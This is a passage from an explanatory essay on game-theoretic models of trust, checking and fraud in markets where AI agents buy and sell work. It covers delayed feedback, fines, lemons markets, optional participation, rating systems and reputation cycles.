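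Since the closed loops have no damping, any delay at all makes them grow. If buyers act on figures that are out of date by a time $\tau$, while sellers react at once, small swings around the equilibrium are multiplied in each cycle of length *T* by roughly

$$e^{2\pi^2 \tau/T}.$$

A delay of 1% of the cycle's length makes the swings about a fifth wider with each cycle. In a year-long cycle, that delay is less than four days.

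How fast the swings grow per cycle depends on the delay relative to the length of the cycle. If AI agents made both ten times shorter, the swings would grow no faster per cycle. But operators may be able to rewrite their agents within hours while complaints still wait for a person to read them, and in that case automation would make the market less stable.

Delay can start a cycle in a population that would otherwise settle into a steady mixture of strategies, such as hawks and doves. *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays* (2017) shows that the mixture can begin to oscillate regularly once the average delay passes a certain length. In *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*, Alboszta and Miękisz found that a mixture becomes unstable when players imitate strategies based on payoffs that are too old. An operator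 that copies whatever earned most last month resembles these imitators. If the delay instead falls between a parent's success and the birth of its offspring, the mixture is stable however long the delay.

One remedy is to predict what the other side will do next. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, study two learners playing matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Their swings grow or shrink exponentially, at a rate proportional to

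$$m - n + \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where *m* is the delay in rounds and *n* is the weight each learner gives to its prediction. With no delay, a weight of 1 makes the swings shrink. A delay of a single round is enough to make them grow again, and raising the weight to 2 reverses that. The proof ignores the limits on what counts as a valid probability, but experiments that respect those limits agree with it. The remedy also slows learning. For a delay of ten rounds, the guarantee of good performance requires steps 66 times smaller than with no delay.

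Diversity among agents can also reduce the swings. *Beliefs and Cooperation* models a group whose members decide whether to cooperate. Long delays cause large oscillations when the agents face little uncertainty, but more uncertainty or more diversity can stabilise the group regardless of the delay. Buyers that all run the same AI model on the same fraud reports would have little such diversity.

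Late information does not always do great harm. In *Delayed and Inconsistent Information and the Evolution of Trust* (Manapat and Rand, 2012), moderate levels of information sustained trust even when investors acted on outdated or conflicting information about the people they entrusted with money. This probably differs from the checking game because investors in this line of models do not choose how much to find out. *The Evolution of Trust* (ProSocial World, 2013) describes the original model, in which an investor has a fixed chance of learning in advance what a trustee will return. If the chance is high enough, everyone is trusting and trustworthy, while an intermediate chance produces constant cycling between trust and distrust. In the checking game, free information on more than a third of deals would likewise keep sellers honest, because it would keep arriving when fraud was rare and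 buyers stopped paying for checks.

### Why a fine leaves fraud where it was

Suppose the market now fines a seller 6 whenever a buyer catches it cheating. A caught cheat ends up with −6 instead of 0, so cheating earns 6(1 − *y*) − 6*y* on average. Honesty now earns more when more than a sixth of buyers check, half the previous threshold. But the fine changes neither the cost of a check nor the loss it prevents, so buyers still gain from checking only when more than 10% of sellers cheat, and fraud at equilibrium stays at 10%.

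| | Buyers who check | Sellers who cheat | Deals in which the seller gets away with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original market | 33% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Fine of 6 for caught cheats | 17% | 10% | 8.3% |
| Honest deals earn sellers 5 instead of 4 | 17% | 10% | 8.3% |
| A check costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 33% | 5% | 3.3% |

With the fine, as many sellers cheat as before but fewer buyers check, so more of the cheating succeeds, as the last column shows. Paying sellers more for honest work has the same effect. But halving the cost of a check halves the fraud, because buyers then check whenever more than 5% of sellers cheat.

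Cycles don't change these averages. Over a full cycle, checking returns to its starting level, so the times when it was worth more than its cost must balance the times when it was worth less. This requires fraud to average 10%. *Oscillations in the Enforcement of Law* (Andreozzi, 2002) shows that the average holds for a broad class of adjustment rules, and even if some players on both sides choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

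In the short run, however, the fine would appear to work very well. If it is introduced when the market is steady, a third of buyers are checking but only a sixth now need to, so fraud drops from 10% to 2%. Someone who evaluated the fine at that point would report that it had cut fraud by four fifths. Fewer buyers then check, until only about 6% do, and fraud climbs to 26%. Halving the cost of a check in the same market also starts a cycle, but fraud then moves between 2% and 10%, so it never exceeds its original level.

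Chance can make fines effective. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with half of the citizens starting as criminals and half of the inspectors inspecting. Very large penalties made crime swing so widely that it came close to zero, where random variation could remove the last criminals. Penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also eliminated it, because deterring crime then took so much inspection that every inspector ended up inspecting. Penalties in between worked worst. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty did not matter, and crime that started out rare tended to take over because the few inspectors stopped inspecting.

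These results depend on crime never returning once it has disappeared. That assumption is hard to defend in an open market, where anyone can register an agent with a new scam. A more realistic solution is for the platform to commit to checking a fixed share of deals, regardless of how much fraud there is, because a fine then deters sellers.

### Checking a familiar partner less often

So far, every deal has been between strangers. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) applies the same idea of trust to long relationships. Two agents play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2. Finding out what the partner did costs 0.25 each time. An agent playing tit-for-tat has to check in every round, so two such agents earn 37.5 each instead of 50.

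A trust-based cooperator starts by playing tit-for-tat. After three cooperative rounds it begins to trust its partner, and from then on it always cooperates and checks only a quarter of the time. If it catches a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. Two of these agents earn about 46.3 each. The trust-based defector, another strategy in the model, is built to exploit them. It cooperates until its partner should have begun to trust it, then defects in every remaining round.

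Han and colleagues let these strategies compete with tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection in a population of 100. Trust-based cooperators were the most common when a check cost up to about 0.3. Tit-for-tat also did well when checks were free, but its share fell quickly as the cost rose. At high costs unconditional defectors prevailed, although there was still more cooperation than without the trust-based strategies.

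In games of about 20 rounds with very high stakes, trust-based defectors dominated because later cooperation could not make up for the losses from a few rounds of exploitation. Longer relationships allowed trust to survive at high stakes. An exploiter planning to cheat on one large job would therefore have good reason to behave well on several small ones first.

How often a trusting agent should check depends on how much a defector would lose if detected. A defector gets 2 a round while undetected, instead of the 1 it would get by cooperating, and nothing after detection. To gain by defecting, it has to stay undetected for about half of the 47 rounds that remain once trust begins. If its partner checks a quarter of the time, it lasts only four rounds on average and ends the game with about 10. In a population of trust-based cooperators, a defector earns more than they do only if they check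 less than about once in 29 rounds.

A few checks are therefore enough, but in an honest population an agent earns slightly more by checking one round in ten than one in four, and more again by checking one in twenty. Selection would push the rate down until defectors could invade, much as in a market of strangers. Han and colleagues did not let the checking rate evolve, so their model cannot show this decline. They found that when checking lowers an agent's payoff only slightly and agents rarely check, adding the trust-based strategies reduces cooperation, since tit-for-tat alone would have provided enough checking.

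*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to other games and to agents that make mistakes. A trust-based cooperator avoids many of the cycles of retaliation that accidental defections set off in tit-for-tat, because it usually isn't checking when they happen. Trust-based strategies raised cooperation most in the prisoner's dilemma when agents made mistakes 2% to 3% of the time. Cutting the checking rate from 25% to 4% reduced cooperation in that game but increased it in games with less to gain from cheating.

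In both studies, the defector knows exactly when its partner will begin to trust it. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for cooperation and advise trusting agents to keep this threshold secret. Secrecy could be difficult for an AI agent that runs on a widely available model, because an exploiter can practise on a copy. Neither study lets an agent regain trust after losing it, which rules out repeated rounds of trust and betrayal between the same two partners.

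### Whether AI agents relax their checks

Language-model agents check less when a partner proves reliable. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) put four agents in a simulated escape room, where each knew the answer to one of four puzzles and the team needed all four answers to get out. An agent could spend a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. An agent that submitted a wrong password died, but if nobody submitted a password, a random agent died. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that controlled how often it was wrong.

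Chen compared each of six models with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. When the scripted partner was always right, four of the models checked about 60% to 85% less with memory than without it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. Of the two smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini checked somewhat less, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed and made almost six checks per game throughout. Despite this caution, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents survived 44% of the games in which the partner sometimes failed, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of their deaths happened because nobody submitted a password.

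The models resumed checking after a partner failed, and their checks then decreased more slowly than they had with a partner that was reliable from the start. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed their extra checks at the partner that had failed, while the two Claude models checked the whole team more. Targeting the partner that failed does little good in a market of strangers, because the buyer won't meet the same cheat again. Checking everyone more is closer to the behavior assumed in the checking game, but it also puts honest sellers under some suspicion.

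The timing of failures mattered more than their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit after two failures in a row, but only 24% after two failures several games apart, about what an even spread would give. An exploiter could therefore attract fewer checks by spacing out its frauds. The scripted partner did not do this, so the experiment shows buyers relaxing and recovering but not sellers responding to them. The experiment also used simple arithmetic puzzles, which are much easier to check than most paid work.

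### Cheaper checks and better fakes

AI could raise or lower the cost of checking. Perret and colleagues suggest that AI agents may be able to monitor others more cheaply than people can. A buyer's agent can run a supplier's code against a thousand tests or read every source in a report, which few human buyers would bother to do. But Han and colleagues argue that AI systems are harder to check than people because they are less transparent, are less able to explain themselves, and may be designed to hide relevant information. Perret and colleagues also say that language models can mass-produce plausible fake reviews, so a buyer may have to check the evidence about a seller as well as the seller's work.

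The checking game helps to separate these effects. Suppose AI makes fakes cheaper to produce, so that cheating a trusting buyer earns 8 instead of 6. Half of the buyers then have to check to deter sellers, but equilibrium fraud remains at 10%. Fakes that are harder to detect do more damage. If a check exposes only a fraction *d* of cheats, buyers find it worthwhile only when

$$x > \frac{1}{10d}.$$

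A check that misses half of all cheats therefore raises fraud to 20%, and two thirds of buyers have to use it. If the check also cost half as much, fraud would not rise, so the fraud rate depends on the cost per cheat detected.

Some kinds of work are probably much harder to check than others. Code that must pass a test is easy to check well. Work of middling quality is much harder, and the buying agents in the *Diagon* market were bad at judging it. An exploiter that knows this will aim for work just good enough to pass. The problem is worst for credence goods, which are products and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them.

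Below a certain accuracy, checking doesn't deter fraud. In the original market, sellers stay honest only if they face at least a one-in-three chance of getting caught. If a check exposes only a quarter of cheats, that chance is at most one in four, so all sellers cheat even when every buyer checks. Here a fine does reduce fraud. With a fine of 6, a one-in-six chance of getting caught is enough to deter sellers, and they face that chance when two thirds of buyers check. Equilibrium fraud then falls from 100% to 40%. At either fraud rate, buyers would still lose money whether they trusted or checked, unless honest deals were very valuable, so many would probably leave.

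## What happens when agents can refuse to trade

A buyer that can neither trust sellers nor easily check their work can stay out of the market. The retailer's agent might skip the sales analysis or do it itself, though less well. If enough buyers stay out, exploiters run out of victims. But honest sellers also lose their customers, and the market recovers only if buyers and honest sellers both return.

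### How a market empties itself

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how some traders leaving a market can cause others to leave. He used the example of used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons") and buyers know only the average quality. His numbers also work for data analyses. Suppose the analyses cost their sellers between $0 and $200 to produce, spread evenly over that range, and each is worth one and a half times its cost to a buyer, so all of them are worth selling.

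Buyers can't tell good work from bad, so they pay at most the average value, $150. Sellers whose work costs them more than $150 leave. The remaining work costs $75 on average and is worth $112.50 to buyers, so the price falls again and the next-best sellers leave. The price drops by a quarter each round and is below $9 after ten rounds. No price stops the decline, because at any price *p* up to $200 the work on offer is worth only 0.75*p* to buyers. Akerlof therefore counts the honest business that never takes place as a cost of dishonesty, along with what cheated buyers lose.

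With only two levels of quality, the market can survive some fraud. Good sellers leave when they value their goods more than buyers value the average one (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001). Suppose a good analysis costs $60 to produce and is worth $100, while a fake costs nothing and is worth nothing. If 30% of sellers offer fakes, buyers will pay up to $70 and honest sellers stay. If more than 40% do, buyers will pay less than $60 and all the honest sellers leave at once.

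Below that threshold, low prices alone could still keep honest sellers away, and their absence could keep prices low. A single buyer can fix this by offering $65, which brings the honest sellers back and gets the buyer work worth $70 on average, but no offer helps above the threshold. Agents that post jobs with a price attached could easily make such an offer.

Real markets with this problem often shrink instead of vanishing. *Durables and Lemons*, by Blundell, Gu and colleagues, uses Danish records of car ownership, income and wealth to estimate how far sale prices fall below the average value of cars because buyers know less than sellers. The gap was 12% of the price in the first year of ownership and declined sharply afterward. People traded their cars less often because of it, but they still traded them.

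Akerlof's model has no mechanism that brings good sellers back to the market. Janssen and Karamychev (2002), in *Cycles and multiple equilibria in the market for durable lemons*, let new sellers with durable goods enter over time. Owners of better goods wait longer to sell, and the market has infinitely many cyclical equilibria in which every good eventually sells. This result probably depends on bad goods leaving the market once someone buys them. An agent that sells worthless analyses can keep selling new ones, so waiting would help honest agents less.

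*Lemon Cycles* describes a mechanism closer to agent markets. High prices attract people who create worthless assets that buyers can't distinguish from productive ones. The fakes lower prices and discourage trade in the productive assets. The quantities of the two kinds of asset then rise and fall like predator and prey populations. Fake services are presumably even cheaper to create than fake assets, so high prices could attract them quickly.

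### A cycle that runs through staying out

In the optional prisoner's dilemma, an agent can cooperate, defect or stay out. Modellers call agents that stay out loners. If either side stays out, no deal happens and both get a small fixed income, here 2. The agent named on the left earns:

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Defector | 5 | 1 | 2 |
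| Loner | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Defectors invade cooperators as in the ordinary game, by earning 5 instead of 3. In a population of defectors, each agent earns 1 but the first loner earns 2, so loners spread. Neither invasion depends on luck, because a single newcomer immediately earns more than the others.

The return to cooperation needs luck. A lone cooperator among loners has no willing partner, so it earns 2 like everyone else. It may disappear, or another agent may happen to copy it. Once there are two cooperators, they sometimes meet and earn 3 each, which gives them an advantage. A lone defector among loners also earns 2, but two defectors that meet earn only 1 each, so selection removes them.

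*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) works out how long each phase lasts if newcomers are rare and agents always copy whoever earns more. A single defector then always takes over a population of cooperators, and a single loner always takes over a population of defectors. A single cooperator has a 50% chance of taking over a population of loners. In the long run, the population spends a quarter of its time cooperating, a quarter defecting and half staying out. The result is for a group game, but the payoffs above give the same probabilities.

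This kind of copying made recovery nearly impossible for tit-for-tat, because its first few agents earn less than the defectors around them. A loner earns more than the defectors from the start, so accurate copying helps the population move away from defection faster.

Without newcomers, however, the population goes through the cycle only once. Szabó and Hauert, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, found that a very large population meeting in random pairs always ends up with everyone staying out. This is because, under the payoffs above, a defector earns 2*x* + *y* more than a cooperator when a share *x* of agents cooperate and a share *y* defect. The gap shrinks as agents leave but never reverses, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors keeps falling.

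Trade can still revive for a while. Suppose 95% of agents stay out, and 0.1% of the remaining 5% are defectors. Under the replicator equation, participation rises to about 56% before falling towards zero. If 2% of the initial participants are defectors, participation peaks at 22%. In both cases, it starts to fall when cooperators drop below 38% of participants.

Larger groups can produce a regular cycle without any newcomers. In the public goods game, each member of a group can pay into a common pot, which is multiplied by *r* and then shared equally among the whole group. Suppose five agents can each put $1 towards a shared dataset and *r* is 3. If all five join the game, each dollar returns only 60 cents to the agent that paid it, so free riders do better. If only two join, each dollar returns $1.50 to the agent that paid it, so paying is worthwhile whatever the other agent does.

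Agents therefore regain the incentive to cooperate when many others stay out. If staying out earns a fixed $1, cooperators earn more than defectors once about 46% of agents stay out. The population then follows closed loops, as in the checking game. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* shows that these loops occur only when *r* is above 2, and that lower values produce only brief bursts of cooperation. It also reports that experiments with people have confirmed the cycle.

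### Fixed partners and cheap checks

Lasting relationships can also keep the cycle going. Szabó and Hauert gave each agent four fixed partners, with a payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0.3 for staying out. When the partners were neighbours on a square grid, different areas went through the cycle at different times, so the overall share of agents using each strategy stayed nearly constant. A platform's overall fraud rate could look steady while fraud rises and falls within each group of trading partners.

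When the links between partners were random, the total numbers of cooperators, defectors and agents staying out oscillated once the payoff for cheating a cooperator exceeded about 1.49. At a payoff of 1.8, about 87% of runs with a million agents ended with everyone staying out, and the other 13% ended with everyone defecting. Up to roughly 1.8, raising the payoff for cheating reduced the average number of defectors because more agents stayed out.

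Checking a partner's strategy can replace refusing to trade in the cycle if the check takes little from an agent's payoff. Guo, Song and colleagues (2020), in *A novel route to cyclic dominance in voluntary social dilemmas*, added "hedgers" to the grid version. A hedger gives up some of its payoff to learn its partner's strategy before each deal, then cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. When the check reduced the payoff by 0.05, hedgers drove out the loners and replaced them in the cycle. Hedgers invaded defectors, and cooperators invaded hedgers because cooperators didn't give up payoff to check. When the reduction was 0.4, hedgers died out and loners were part of the cycle again. At 0.22, the outcome depended on the temptation to cheat, and all four strategies survived in a narrow range.

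A market where checking is easy could therefore go through the cycle while most trade continues. Where checking is hard, as it probably is for work of middling quality, a wave of fraud would more likely end with agents refusing to trade.

### When trust does not come back

Trust cannot recover in the N-player trust game, where even a few dishonest trustees drive the share of trusters to zero. In one example from Abbass and colleagues, honest trustees keep six times the money they receive and return the same amount, while dishonest ones keep eight times. Dishonest trustees always earn a third more than honest ones, so the honest share of trustees falls as long as anyone hands over money.

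The decline can begin with a rapid rise in the number of honest trustees. This happens when nearly all agents are trusters and dishonest trustees are extremely rare, because honest trustees earn far more than trusters. Dishonest trustees then come to outnumber honest ones. In this example, a truster gets its money back only if at least a sixth of trustees are honest. By the end, fewer than a sixth are, so an agent that went back to trusting would lose money.

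Lim and Masuda (2023) object in *To Trust or Not to Trust* that trusters in this game cannot refuse to trust and can only copy the trustees and become trustees themselves. This describes buying and selling poorly, since a retailer's agent would not start selling data analysis just because sellers earn more.

In their version, investors and trustees keep their roles and copy only others in the same role, and investors can decline to invest. An honest deal earns each side 0.6, but if the trustee cheats, the trustee earns 1 and the investor loses 1. Investors therefore gain on average only if more than 62.5% of trustees are honest. Without outside incentives, investors still end up refusing to invest, even though up to 62.5% of trustees may be honest by then.

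This collapse may not be permanent. When nobody invests, honest and dishonest trustees both earn nothing, so selection favours neither. Lim and Masuda studied infinitely large populations, where chance has no effect. In a finite population, the honest share could drift above 62.5% by chance and bring investors back, much as a lucky pair of cooperators can restart trade among loners.

A modest reward for honest trustees makes the recovery systematic. In the simplest case, with equal numbers of investors and trustees, an honest trustee earns less than a cheating one by 0.4 times the share of investors who invest. A reward of 0.2 therefore makes honesty more profitable than cheating when fewer than half of investors invest. When investment stops, the number of honest trustees grows until investing is worthwhile again. Investors then return, cheating becomes more profitable, and investors leave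 again. These swings repeat in closed loops. They die away if each additional investor adds less value than the last, and grow if each adds more.

Over a full cycle, a larger reward for honesty increases trust but not honesty. Raising the reward from 0.1 to 0.3 raises average investment from 25% to 75%, while the average share of honest trustees stays at 62.5%. The cycle ends only if the reward is above 0.4, and then everyone invests and every trustee is honest. Rewarding investors instead can backfire. Everyone invests and every trustee cheats if the reward for investing exceeds 1, which is the most an investor can lose, and trustees get little or no reward for honesty.

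*To Be a Truster or Not to Be* (Lim and Masuda, 2024), by the same researchers, studies agents that both buy and sell. Each agent alternates between the two roles and earns the average of their payoffs. Trust never survives when these agents meet at random, but it can on networks. On networks where a few agents have many connections, placing trusting and honest agents in the best-connected positions at the start considerably increases their final share.

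### When the starting point decides

Ratings can give a market two stable outcomes. Masuda and Nakamura (2011), in *Coevolution of trustful buyers and cooperative sellers in the trust game*, modelled buyers and sellers that almost never meet twice. Each seller's latest buyer rates it good or bad, and every other buyer can see the rating. Some buyers always buy, some never buy, some buy only from sellers with good ratings, and some buy only from sellers with bad ratings.

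In one outcome, buyers refuse to buy and every seller cheats. A buyer that starts to rely on ratings gains nothing, because the only sellers with good ratings are cheats that were rated good by mistake. In the other outcome, most sellers are honest, and some buyers always buy while others follow the ratings. For example, suppose an honest deal gives each side a payoff of 0.6, cheating has the same payoffs as in Lim and Masuda's game, 2% of ratings are wrong, and buyers act against their own rule 10% of the time. Then 98% of sellers are honest, even though about 54% of buyers ignore the ratings.

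The ratings limit the growth of careless buyers, even though their share is already so large that another cycle might seem likely. Some badly rated sellers are honest ones that received a wrong rating, and they can regain a good rating only if somebody buys from them. When more buyers ignore ratings, these honest sellers recover faster, so cheats make up a larger share of the sellers that still have bad ratings. Buyers then gain less from ignoring ratings and start to follow them again. This moves the market back towards the honest outcome after a small disturbance.

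After a large disturbance, the market may end up with no trade. Masuda and Nakamura removed the buyers that prefer badly rated sellers and ran the model from many starting points. Every run ended in either honest trade or no trade, with no lasting cycle. More starting points led to honest trade when honest deals were more valuable and when more buyers gave informative ratings. If no buyers gave informative ratings, trade always collapsed.

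### Which assumptions lead to collapse, two outcomes or a cycle

| Main assumption | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers know only average quality, and good sellers can leave | Akerlof | Collapse, if the average is too low |
| Cheating always pays sellers more, and nothing rewards honesty when trade stops | Abbass and colleagues; Lim and Masuda without rewards | Collapse |
| Ratings last, and most buyers can see them | Masuda and Nakamura | Honest trade or no trade, depending on the start |
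| Staying out beats mutual defection, and newcomers keep arriving | Optional prisoner's dilemma | Irregular cycle |
| Withdrawal makes groups small enough for cooperation to pay | Public goods game with *r* above 2 | Regular cycle |
| Honest sellers get a modest reward even when nobody trades | Lim and Masuda with rewards | Cycle or a steady mix |

The optional prisoner's dilemma with newcomers is the best model of a market that agents can leave and re-enter almost freely. A buyer's agent usually has a fallback, and it can test the market with a one-dollar job instead of committing to return. The market would collapse permanently only if these tests kept failing. That could happen if honest sellers switched off their agents when business stopped while exploiters left theirs running.

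Easy entry also helps exploiters. If they return as quickly as honest agents, each revival starts with more exploiters, which in the earlier example cut peak participation from 56% to 22%. If agents can leave and return easily, revivals will therefore probably be frequent but small.

The honest outcome in Masuda and Nakamura's model could last much longer, but only if ratings stay with a seller when it leaves. If a seller with a bad rating can return under a new name, buyers that follow ratings are much less able to deter cheating.

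## How a seller builds a reputation and then spends it

A seller that cannot change its name can still exploit buyers who rely on ratings. It can deal honestly until it has a good record, cheat a buyer, and then repair the record with more honest deals. This cycle makes the market's overall fraud rate rise and fall only if many sellers cheat at about the same time. If a thousand sellers each cheat on every tenth sale but all started at different times, about a tenth of sales are fraudulent on any given day.

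Economists also disagree about whether a seller that has cheated would try to repair its record. The answer depends on how much a good record is worth and how long a bad deal stays visible.

### How much a reputation can secure

Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms in a single online market*, treat a reputation as collateral for a seller's claims. They study Pokémon cards on eBay, where the value of a card depends on its condition and buyers cannot judge that from a listing. Suppose 30% of cards are in top condition and the rest are worthless. Buyers who know nothing more will pay 30% of the top value, while buyers who believe a seller's description will pay all of it. A false description therefore gains the seller 70% of the value. If the bad feedback would cost the seller $70 in future business, lying pays only for cards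 worth more than $100. In general, if a share *h* of items are good and a lie costs the seller *L* in future business, lying about an item worth *V* pays when

$$V > \frac{L}{1-h}.$$

Kido and Ohtsubo assume that *L* grows with the seller's reputation, so a better-known seller can make believable claims about more expensive cards. The 960,029 listings they studied fit this assumption. Sellers with better reputations relied more on their own descriptions, and sellers of expensive cards relied more on paid grading by an independent company. Sellers with better reputations also switched to grading at higher card values. Reputation raised the prices of cards that sellers had graded themselves, but not of professionally graded ones. But the listings don't identify which descriptions were false, so they can't be used to test whether sellers lie more once a card is worth more than their collateral.

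Many rating systems count deals and ignore their value, so a seller can earn a record on cheap items and use it to sell expensive ones. *Reputation Premium and Reputation Management* (Fan, Ju and Xiao, 2016) mentions a case that Brown and Morgan studied on eBay. The seller sold jokes for a penny each to collect positive feedback, then switched to selling undeveloped land. The land's buyers were relying on feedback from the joke sales, though the land may have been exactly as described.

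### Why a seller would cheat and then start again

In the collateral model, the future loss from a lie is a given amount. In practice, it depends on how long buyers can see the bad deal and how they react to it. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) studies a seller that meets a long series of buyers, each of whom sees only the seller's last few deals. The seller is either always honest or strategic, meaning that it does whatever earns it the most over time.

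After a strategic seller cheats, every buyer who sees the bad deal knows the seller is strategic. These buyers still trust it, a little at first and then more, because they know it wants to restore its record. Once the bad deal is too old for new buyers to see, they cannot tell the seller from an honest one, and it cheats them. Liu and Skrzypacz call the growth of trust a "reputation bubble". The informed buyers help to inflate it, like speculators who buy an overpriced share because they expect to sell it in time.

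A related model by Knutsen (2024), in *Endogenous Prices in Markets with Reputational Concerns*, is simple enough to calculate. Suppose good work is worth $100 to a buyer and costs the seller $50, while worthless work costs nothing. Half of sellers are always honest. Each seller names its price, and buyers can see the quality it chose in the last five periods, even in periods when nobody bought. If a strategic seller cares about future income almost as much as present income, it goes through these six steps:

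| Honest periods since it last cheated | Price | Chance that the buyer buys | What the strategic seller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 44% | Good work |
| 1 | $100 | 65% | Good work |
| 2 | $100 | 76% | Good work |
| 3 | $100 | 82% | Good work |
| 4 | $100 | 84% | Good work |
| 5 (the record is clean) | $86 | 100% | Cheats |

The price falls at the end because a clean record doesn't prove that a seller is honest. Honest sellers always have one, and strategic sellers have one a sixth of the time, so six in seven sellers with clean records are honest. Buyers will therefore pay six sevenths of $100, or about $86. Buyers who can see a bad deal in the seller's record get what they paid for, because they correctly expect the seller to be rebuilding its reputation, but one in seven buyers who see a clean record gets nothing.

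The seller rebuilds its reputation after cheating because this costs less than maintaining a good one. Good work costs the seller $50, but only when someone buys. Right after it cheats, buyers buy only 44% of the time, so good work costs about $22 on average. Once its record is clean, every buyer buys, and good work costs the full $50.

This reasoning changes if buyers name the price. Knutsen shows that there is then always an equilibrium in which the seller builds a reputation and keeps it. Suppose buyers can see only the seller's last deal. If the seller cheated, the next buyer offers $50 less than usual, exactly what the seller saved by cheating. Buyers continue to buy, so being honest no longer costs the seller less when its record is bad. A marketplace where buying agents post jobs with prices attached might avoid the cycle this way, although the discount gives the seller only just enough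 reason to be honest.

When prices play no part, short memory also does not always produce a cycle. Levine (2021) describes an equilibrium in which a seller with a good reputation is honest and keeps that reputation.

### A market where sellers never rebuild

Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, goes further and rules the cycle out for a whole class of games. The main example is a market for customised goods. A seller can tailor an order to the buyer or ship standard goods, and a buyer can keep the whole order or return part of it. With numbers that satisfy Pei's conditions, the payoffs are:

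| | Buyer keeps the whole order | Buyer returns part |
|---|---|---|
| Seller tailors the goods | Seller 0.8, buyer 1 | Seller −0.2, buyer 0.8 |
| Seller ships standard goods | Seller 1, buyer −0.8 | Seller 0.3, buyer 0 |

A seller gains 0.2 by cheating a buyer who keeps everything, and 0.5 by cheating one who returns part of the order, because tailored goods are hard to resell. The seller therefore gains less from cheating as buyers trust more. Liu and Skrzypacz, like Knutsen, assume that the seller gains more as trust rises, since a seller saves the cost of good work only when somebody buys.

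Pei's buyers know how many good and bad deals the seller made in its last *K* sales, but not the order. Liu and Skrzypacz's buyers also see the order, so they can react differently to a new bad deal than to one about to drop out of the record.

To see why no seller rebuilds a clean record, suppose the record covers the last ten sales and a seller cheats when its record is clean, then works its way back. Just before it gets there, its record has nine good deals and a bad one that is about to drop out. An honest deal would make the record clean, and cheating would leave it with one new bad deal. A seller whose record is already clean faces the same two outcomes. The seller would therefore be honest when the old bad deal is still on its record and cheat once it is gone only if cheating gained more with a clean record. In Pei's game, this requires buyers to trust a seller with one bad deal at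 least as much as a seller with none.

But in that case, going back to a clean record is never the seller's best plan. The seller could instead cheat every time the old bad deal drops out of the record, so that buyers always see exactly one. Buyers cannot see the order of the deals, so they would trust the seller just as much throughout. In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, by contrast, every equilibrium contains the cycle that Pei excludes.

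A strategic seller can thus give up a clean record at most once, which makes clean records reliable. If a share *π* of sellers are always honest and the chance of another sale is *δ*, a buyer who sees a full, clean record faces a risk of cheating no greater than

$$\frac{(1-\delta)(1-\pi)}{\pi}.$$

With one honest seller in ten and a 99% chance of another sale, the risk is at most 9%. The seller also benefits, because by always being honest it can secure close to the 0.8 that an honest seller earns from trusting buyers. Pei proves this even when buyers see only one past sale, whereas earlier results of this kind required buyers to have long memories.

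Some AI services resemble customised goods. If an agent prepares an analysis for one retailer and the retailer rejects it, nobody else may want it, whereas a generic report could be sold to another customer. An agent that starts work only after a buyer has committed to pay is closer to Knutsen's seller. A marketplace could contain both kinds of work, and sellers might cycle in one but not the other.

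### How a longer record can weaken punishment

A seller that never restores a clean record may still be able to cheat regularly, depending on how much risk buyers accept. In Pei's example, keeping the whole order instead of returning part of it leaves a buyer 0.2 better off if the seller was honest and 0.8 worse off if it cheated. Keeping the whole order is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of cheating is no more than 20%.

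Suppose the seller cheats once every *K* sales, where *K* is also the length of the record. Every buyer then sees exactly one bad deal. Buyers know that the seller is strategic but not when it last cheated, so each has a 1/*K* chance of being cheated. With a record of four sales, the chance is 25% and buyers stop trusting the seller, which makes cheating unprofitable. With five sales, the chance is exactly 20% and buyers are indifferent. With ten, the chance is 10%, so buyers keep trusting the seller even though they know it cheats, and it earns an average of 0.82 per sale, compared with 0.8 for constant honesty.

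A still longer record does not necessarily reduce cheating, because the seller can fit more bad deals into it:

| Sales that buyers can see | Bad deals they will tolerate | Share of sales on which the seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Almost none |
| 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 9 | 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% |

A longer record lets more buyers see each bad deal, but gives each of them less reason to act on it. Pei proves that when the record is shorter than the cutoff, which is five sales here, a patient strategic seller is honest in almost every sale in every equilibrium. This result requires that some sellers are always honest. Without them, constant cheating and distrust can be an equilibrium no matter how short the record is.

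Above the cutoff, regular cheating is possible but not inevitable. Buyers could deter it by refusing to deal with any seller that has a bad deal on its record, but an individual buyer who expects the seller to cheat only once in ten sales would have no interest in refusing. The result also requires that buyers can't see the order of the deals. A buyer who could see dates and knew the seller's pattern would know when to stay away, so a platform that chooses a longer rating window should probably show dates as well.

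### Sellers that erase bad deals

In all of these models, sellers have to wait for a bad deal to drop out of the record. On real platforms, they may be able to bribe or threaten a buyer into deleting a review. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) lets a strategic seller erase a bad deal for less than it saved by cheating, while honest sellers never erase anything. Buyers see the remaining deals, but not how many are missing or how long the seller has been in business.

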